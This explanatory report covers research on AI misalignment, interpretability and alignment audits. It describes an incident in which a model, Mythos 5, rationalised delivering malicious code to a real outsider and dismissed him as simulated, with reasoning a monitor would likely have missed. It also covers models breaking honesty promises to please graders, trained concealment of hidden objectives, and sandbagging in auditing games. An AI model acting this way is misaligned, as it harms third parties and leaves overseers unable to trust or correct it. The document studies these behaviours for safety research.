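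Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI too, although many human programmers use such assistants. The model also reasoned in a circle that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes looked blocked, so this target must be part of the exercise. It took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, even though Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the attack continue.

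They call this "motivated reasoning". As further evidence, they report that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, and that it was more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task. The one-sidedness alone is weak evidence, because an agent that had mostly met simulated exercises would make the same kind of mistake. The 16-correction replays are harder to explain that way, but the answers and the attacks came from separate continuations, so the model may have reached a different conclusion in each.

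Bad reasoning of this kind also makes an agent harder to supervise. In another incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate. That incident was one of four in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, the company had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare, although Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first scan, and it might have accepted some of the same bad reasoning.

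### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 new simulated exercises to find out how common the behaviour was. Each had a specified target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not try, the usual reason it stopped.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
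|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
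| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score but are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly abandoned the attack because it predicted failure, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model ran out of room for its record in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because in 89% of runs it correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, and it may behave differently when the results are real.

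Later Claude models appeared to improve dramatically, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has spotted a test may not behave well in real use, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

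eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that severely harmful actions also became less common in a separate Anthropic assessment, falling from roughly 80% of simulated runs with an earlier Mythos to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. The newer model's rate is still about a hundred times the one AISI found for it. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so neither number is a good estimate of how often the model would do harm in ordinary use.

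### What internal activity adds

AISI's evidence is what the models did and what they wrote, either while reasoning or in answer to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify what the models wrote, though they could not have understood the incident without it. A model might also suspect that it is being tested and never write that down.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The company can also study the activity inside its models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity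 represented its situation as an evaluation, but its output did not mention this.

Anthropic has since used internal evidence to score models' awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed such awareness connected to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't apply to AISI's exercises, which were separate from the audits, but they are another reason to be wary when newer models behave well in a test.

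cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may refuse an attack it would otherwise have made, but it may also attack if it thinks everyone around it is simulated and so sees no victim. Mythos 5 justified itself that way in July.

### Grader preferences in one training run

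Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training encouraged the bad reasoning. If a model gets a reward whenever it completes a task, training may favour conclusions that let it continue, whether or not they are true. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they did not have the details of Anthropic's training. OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research had better access in a related experiment, because they could test saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run.

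*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model was following what its developers wanted or what its grader rewarded. The model behaves the same either way when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained these claims into the copies because a capable model might have disbelieved them in a prompt or recognised the test.

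Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Its 87% rate of breaking the promise was also close to its rate before anyone changed its beliefs. In 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation mark, later checkpoints again followed the grader's preferences more often. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so training does not seem to have made the model more obedient to everyone.

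A second experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with versions of it that other people had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model's behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the cheating versions' behaviour shifted 86 points.

These results make it quite plausible that reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward. But the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, the beliefs were artificial, and the trend varied between tests. The experiments also do not show that Mythos 5 was thinking about a grader in July. It may just have learned to keep going until a task was done, which would be enough to explain the attack.

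### Why a habit that pays everywhere spreads

Pleasing the grader scores well in almost any environment, so Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely on it more. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), published in December by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward seeking.

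A toy calculation shows why. Suppose that training consists of 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over N environments, and that each attempt strengthens a habit by the number of points the habit earns. A local trick earns 1 point, but only in its own environment. The habit of working out what the grader checks earns just 0.4 points, but it earns them everywhere. Their total reinforcement is then

local trick: (1,000 ÷ N) × 1
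grader habit: 1,000 × 0.4 = 400

| Environments | Each local trick | Grader habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 10 | 400 |

With three or more environments, the general habit gets more reinforcement than any single trick, even though the right trick is more useful in each one. For the same reason, varied training is a good remedy for narrow shortcuts. Pomerleau's altered road images stopped his network from steering by the grass because doing so no longer worked often enough.

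However, doing what the user wants is also a general habit. If every grader rewarded exactly that, it too would earn 400, and the rewards would favor neither habit. Suppose instead that the graders in 5 of the 100 environments are flawed and reward work that only looks finished. Doing what the user wants earns nothing there, so its total falls to 950 × 0.4 = 380, while the grader habit stays at 400. The lead is small, but it could grow over a long training run because a stronger habit appears more often and collects more rewards.

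In this example, variety removes the narrow tricks, and flaws in the grading determine which general habit prevails. Better grading would therefore help, but it would not fully solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward seeker which correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same high reward as a well-intentioned model, so training cannot penalise it.

### How far alignment training carries

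Developers also train models directly to behave well. They cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so it matters whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others.

*Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, gives some encouraging evidence. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. On a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero. Giving advice is different from acting, so the model had apparently learned something broader than approved answers. It also helped to train on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

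Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. KataGo's training against ring attacks had a similar weakness.

Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing what often happens, so this is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can carry over a long way. Together, the two suggest that the content of the training matters a great deal, and that developers should not assume a behaviour is general because of a good score on one test.

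Mythos 5 shows where the transfer may fail. Given a few facts, it could usually identify the attack as wrong, so at least its stated judgement was sound, but it did not act on that judgement during a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may generalise less well to such tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information to check. A fictional dilemma is probably closer to a direct question than to days of failed attempts at a security exercise, so Kutasov and colleagues' result may not apply to such tasks.

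Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed, but it lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The July behaviour looks context-dependent, and a test made up of questions would probably have missed it.

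### Would a more structured system have behaved better?

These failures show that black-box training can produce dangerous habits that developers do not notice at first. The evidence does not support the much stronger claim that such training can never be made safe. Developers trained all eight models in AISI's comparison in broadly the same way, yet the rate of attempted attacks ranged from 60% to zero. If even part of the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 reflects better alignment, the method can be improved. If the fall comes entirely from the newer model's awareness of the test, developers would have a less aligned model than they thought and a less useful test.

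A system with more structure might have done the same thing. For example, a planner could have an explicit, readable model of the network and the internet, and the single goal of obtaining the protected data. A maintainer who can approve code would be one more route to that goal, and the planner would try it if the other routes were blocked. Anyone could read the plan, but it would be just as harmful, because the goal includes no penalty for harming outsiders and a readable architecture does not add one by itself.

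The planner's designers could add a penalty for harm or a list of machines it may contact, but operators can impose such a list on a black-box agent too. AISI is now building finer network controls and live monitoring into its exercises, on the principle that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits. Strict enough controls would have blocked the July attack regardless of how Mythos 5 works internally.

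The replays do point to one advantage of explicit structure. Sixteen corrections changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. A planner that penalises harm to real people would have a specific entry for whether the maintainer is real, and would use it to choose its actions. Correcting that entry would change the plan or reveal a fault that an engineer could trace. Similar structure let AXIOM's developers see why recoloured objects confused their program. But AXIOM's world contained only a few coloured shapes. A planner on the open internet would have to judge from names, profiles and timestamps whether someone is real, and it would probably have to learn how from data. The learned part could make the same bad inferences as Mythos 5, and the planner would then act on them.

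## Reading a trained network: the dispute over whether neurons are legible

AISI had to judge Mythos 5 by what it did and wrote. Researchers can also study why a model acts as it does by reading its internal activity, as Pomerleau did with ALVINN, one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time. His method works only if a single neuron has a function that a person can name. For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons in large networks usually don't, and they built elaborate tools to get around the problem. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to convince them, argued that the whole field, himself included, had misread the evidence.

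### A neuron for cats and cars

The most famous evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it appears to have several unrelated functions. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer.

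Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to check. When the cat-and-car neuron fires, an engineer can't tell from that neuron alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car. The problem gets worse when the engineer traces a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. If every neuron has two possible meanings, a chain of ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings.

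### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Geometrically, the activity of n neurons is a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature is a direction in that space. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other, but the space has room for only n of them. A network with more features than neurons therefore has to use directions that are not quite perpendicular.

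The smallest example has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network reads a feature from the two neurons by multiplying each neuron's activity by the matching entry in the feature's direction, adding the products, and setting the total to zero if it is negative.

| In the picture | Activity of the two neurons | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
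|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat, car and boat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature comes through perfectly when it occurs alone, but two at once come through at half strength and three cancel out completely, so the scheme works only if the features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons polysemantic, since cars raise the second neuron's activation and boats lower it.

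Interference is much milder in large networks. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 in the example. By a standard estimate, more than 70 billion directions fit in such a space with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. The small overlaps still add up. With 100 other features active, the combined error is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which a network could probably tolerate, but with 10,000 active it is about 1, as large as the signal.

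The overlaps would be arbitrary, which would make the network hard to read. If cats and cars share a neuron only because they seldom interfere, cats and teapots might have worked just as well. Cammarata compares the result to a knot that could have formed in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher could learn almost nothing about how the network works from what a neuron groups together. The researcher would have to untangle the features before studying anything else.

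### How a sparse autoencoder untangles activity

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do the untangling. Let x be the list of numbers that describes the original network's activity at one layer. In a basic version, the encoder turns x into a longer list f, and the decoder uses f to rebuild x:

encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)
decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d
loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

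The W's and b's are the autoencoder's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f measures how strongly one candidate feature is present, and the matching column of W_d gives that feature's direction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in f, so that only a few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

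In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could rebuild the activity (1, 0) from f = (1, 0, 0), which represents a cat and nothing else. It could also use f = (3, 2, 2), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Both rebuild the activity exactly, but their sparsity sums are 1 and 7, so training favours the first.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder's values slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the entry for a cat is 0.95 instead of 1, because the smaller value reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Some later designs keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead of penalising their total. Either way, the loss doesn't measure what the features mean or how the original network uses its activity. A person or a language model has to name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

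### What the features were worth

In 2023, Anthropic researchers studied a one-layer language model whose neurons were so hard to read that the median one scored 0 out of 14 on their scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The features from a sparse autoencoder were much easier to name. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a Claude model, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Amplification is stronger evidence than a convincing label because it shows that the feature can change what the model does.

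The reconstructions were much less impressive. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, wrote that when a good autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a language model's activity at one layer, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit means replacing the activity at several layers, which could do more damage. Bushnaq also thought the usual way of reporting the loss hid the problem, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly agreed, but replied that converting loss into computation is difficult and guessed that the autoencoders could still be useful.

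These figures describe the autoencoders of 2024 and are now dated. They still matter because anyone who studies only the features cannot see what the reconstruction leaves out. If an autoencoder misses a rare but dangerous computation, the list of features may look complete and harmless.

Sparse autoencoders had mixed results on practical tasks. According to notes for a Latent Space podcast episode, classifiers trained directly on a model's raw activity sometimes do better than autoencoder features at detecting invented facts, harmful intent and personal information. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Chris Potts of Stanford University helped to create, sparse autoencoders were worse than simple baselines at steering a model's output, though according to a later paper they could beat those baselines. By the time that paper appeared, some laboratories were already putting less effort into sparse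 autoencoders.

A plausible feature may also be weak evidence of what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance, found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

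### Cammarata's second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. His essay is mainly about whether the untangling was ever necessary. He had shared the field's pessimism, and he starts with the examples that persuaded him.

He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and later neurons can use other features to tell cats from cars. But this sort of explanation is weak because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. A fair test would use new pictures to check that the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and much less to cats seen from an angle that hides the V.

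The second example is the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah saw a car feature in InceptionV1 apparently spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of them for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition, in which a network builds new detectors partly from old ones.

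It was the only such circuit the two of them had shown, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. This is a gap in the evidence for superposition, but it may exist partly because much of the field moved on to autoencoder features and spent less time tracing connections between neurons.

Cammarata instead offers a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and grows related offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs, but watching it during training would show how it got from one to the other.

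This history makes the mixture much less arbitrary than superposition would, but it does not entirely remove the practical problem. An engineer who had labelled the neuron "iy" and looked no further would still be surprised when "do it yourself" activated it.

The most convincing part of the essay is an experiment on the network's architecture. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's muddled last layer on ordinary design faults, which made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools, which made the muddle look worse. Other researchers have since changed such architectures to help deep layers learn better. When Cammarata applied similar improvements without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

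He also trained versions of the repaired network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most, but they were broadly legible too. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixing in InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, because InceptionV1 only has to sort photographs into about a thousand categories.

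The repair complicates the choice between black-box training and built-in knowledge. Nobody built the concept of a car into the network or designed it to be readable. Researchers had changed the architecture to improve learning, and legibility came as a side effect. Stockfish's developers, by contrast, lost legibility when they replaced a readable formula with a stronger network. Other researchers constrain a model's architecture to make it readable, but Cammarata's result suggests that some of the benefit may come from ordinary engineering improvements.

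### Counting a neuron's jobs

In a transformer, the neurons are in a part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes a single number, a, from its input and then adds

a × w

to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Training fixes the list w, so a neuron always adds the same thing in different amounts. In many current models a can be negative, in which case the neuron adds the opposite of w. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and examines them separately.

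In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights. By contrast, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata reported in 2023 that it could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

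The two projects studied different models with different tools and counted different things, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much neurons have changed. Some of the difference comes from better tools, some from a looser definition of what counts as one job, and some may come from better-trained models.

Cammarata explains in a long note that the number of jobs a neuron appears to have depends on how its responses are counted. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job if only strong responses count, but may have several if weak ones are included. Similarly, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The count also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages are treated as one thing or two. In small samples that he examined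 more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong responses. He doesn't think any single score is very important, but included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

The Titanic neuron also showed a fault in his tools. Some of its seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", but the tool looked only at earlier text and missed the connection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a clearer example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by these inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. An existing automatic description of it did not mention John.

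Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, therefore looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata, but this test would miss a neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

### The companion paper and an outside test

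*Media Monitor* reports that Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

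Three weeks later, his colleagues published the promised technical results in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few groups of neurons called experts. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activity at every step. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so at any moment the model seems to rely mostly on a small share of its neurons. Bushnaq's warning applies here too, since a small percentage rise in loss may represent a lot of training computation.

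Tigges and colleagues then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways.

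- Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with activity guessed from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

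The last test is hard to pass with a vague label, so passing it largely answers the charge that the essay was only a hunch. But the 95% figure still allows many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the description gives the wrong answer 5% of the time for both active and inactive passages, it would produce about 50 false alarms for every correct detection. That may be good enough for understanding what a neuron usually does, but it would be a poor way to detect a rare danger.

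Both the essay and the paper come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in models being readable, so outside tests are valuable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the claim about weak activity on 23 open models. It kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. The table shows the results for the dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token.

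| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose in every family, because larger models have so many more neurons. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 33 days without a break to read the descriptions of the neurons behind one token from the largest Gemma 3 model.

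The group also counted a set of neurons that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that set included, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Tigges and colleagues' rule, compared with the 7.8% they reported for the experts alone.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts inputs among experts. If a router sent one expert only recipes, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in cooking. The group has not yet checked Goodfire's model for this effect, and the finding may not carry over because that model's routing depends much less on which token it is given.

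The title "LLMs are not already clean" is stronger than these results justify. They show that a model uses many neurons at once, but each of those neurons could still have a clear function. The group is preparing a separate study of the 90% claim.

### Where superposition might remain

A network may have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its neurons. Linsefors limits this prediction to well-trained models close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

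Part of the argument is that if features overlapped everywhere, each layer would take in interference from earlier layers and add its own. Linsefors thinks the burden of correcting these errors would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. The need for compression is also much greater in the residual stream. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons write to a stream only a few thousand numbers wide, so their contributions cannot all be perpendicular. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler components. It found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition would suggest more.

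If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's account of neurons can be largely correct without the idea of superposition being wrong in general. Researchers would still need a way to read the residual stream, which connects the neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, seems to expect this. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he considers MLPs fairly tractable already but predicts that people will need different kinds of tools for the residual stream and attention.

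A single fact may also be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable, although no single neuron contained it.

### From naming neurons to predicting behaviour

Even a correct name for every neuron would not tell anyone what a model will do. Suppose that an agent has one neuron for "the task is unfinished", with activity 0.9, and another for "this would harm a real person", with activity 1.0. It attacks if the weighted total is above zero. In one agent, the weights give

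2 × 0.9 − 1 × 1.0 = 0.8, so it attacks.

In another they give

1 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.0 = −1.1, so it stops.

The neurons have the same names and activity in both agents, but the agents use them differently, and that difference is visible only in the connections. Mythos 5 may have been in a similar position during AISI's replays, when it could usually say that the attack would harm a real person but attacked anyway. In a real model, far more than two neurons are involved in such a choice, and they affect one another over many layers and thousands of tokens.

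Names are also little help when the trouble is something the network lacks, such as KataGo's missing idea of a ring.

*Media Monitor* reports an objection from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which has no connection to the ARC puzzles. Hilton says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is probably so far from Cammarata's 90% because Cammarata is counting neurons whose job a person can name, while Hilton is judging how much of the computation people can explain. There is no agreed way to measure how much people can explain, so 0.01% is best taken as a rough judgement that the amount is tiny.

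Neuron names can be useful even when they fall well short of a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most appeared to leave the knowledge in place but hidden, and examining the neurons helped to show how. Testing a model with questions could miss this, because it may answer wrongly whether the knowledge is hidden or gone.

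Safety also depends on behaviour that nobody has seen yet. In the reply *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but compares them with the field's original hopes, which included anticipating problems in future models. A description based on familiar text may not cover what a neuron does in an unfamiliar situation. testingthewaters also points out that it is unknown whether the techniques work on leading companies' models, whose architectures are not public.

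Hilton's colleague Michael Winer (2026) describes a much more demanding aim in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He hopes to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophic failure from the algorithm a model has learned, without needing an example of one. Ordinary tests are poor at finding such failures. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of ten million, a test of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a billion conversations with the public would produce about 100 catastrophes.

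In this plan, researchers would watch a model during training and record structure as it forms. They would use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves, combine the estimate with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and then train the model to reduce the estimated risk. Neurons with clear functions could be part of the recorded structure. But the plan also needs estimators that work on a wide range of computations, which Winer lists among the ingredients still required.

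## Audits: whether looking inside a model reveals its aims

Winer's plan needs mathematics that nobody has worked out, and AI companies can't wait for it. Before each release, they have to decide whether a model is safe enough with only a partial understanding of how it works. Some of the evidence comes from alignment audits, which are searches for aims or habits the developers did not intend. Auditors may question the model, search its training data or study its internal activity.

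When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the auditors missed something or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore practise with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a secret objective and other teams try to discover it. Researchers call such a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease.

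### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. To plant a form of reward seeking, they trained a language model on invented documents about errors in the automatic graders used in training, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from the graders. The researchers also trained it to conceal that aim.

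Three of the four teams found the model's objective. All three had its weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

The game is weaker evidence for looking inside models than it seems. Every team with the weights also had the data, so the results can't show how much the internal tools contributed. The data included documents that described the planted errors in plain language, so a team could find the answer with a good search. An aim that arose by accident during reinforcement learning would leave no such documents.

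### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at AISI. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers choose safeguards partly according to what a model can do, so a model that sandbags on a test of a dangerous ability might get weaker safeguards.

One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. The team also gave some of the models harmless quirks to see whether auditors would mistake oddness for deceit. The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 when training was also allowed.

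In the first phase, the auditors judged only one model correctly, when coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they declared fit for release was sandbagging. One of the honest models was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

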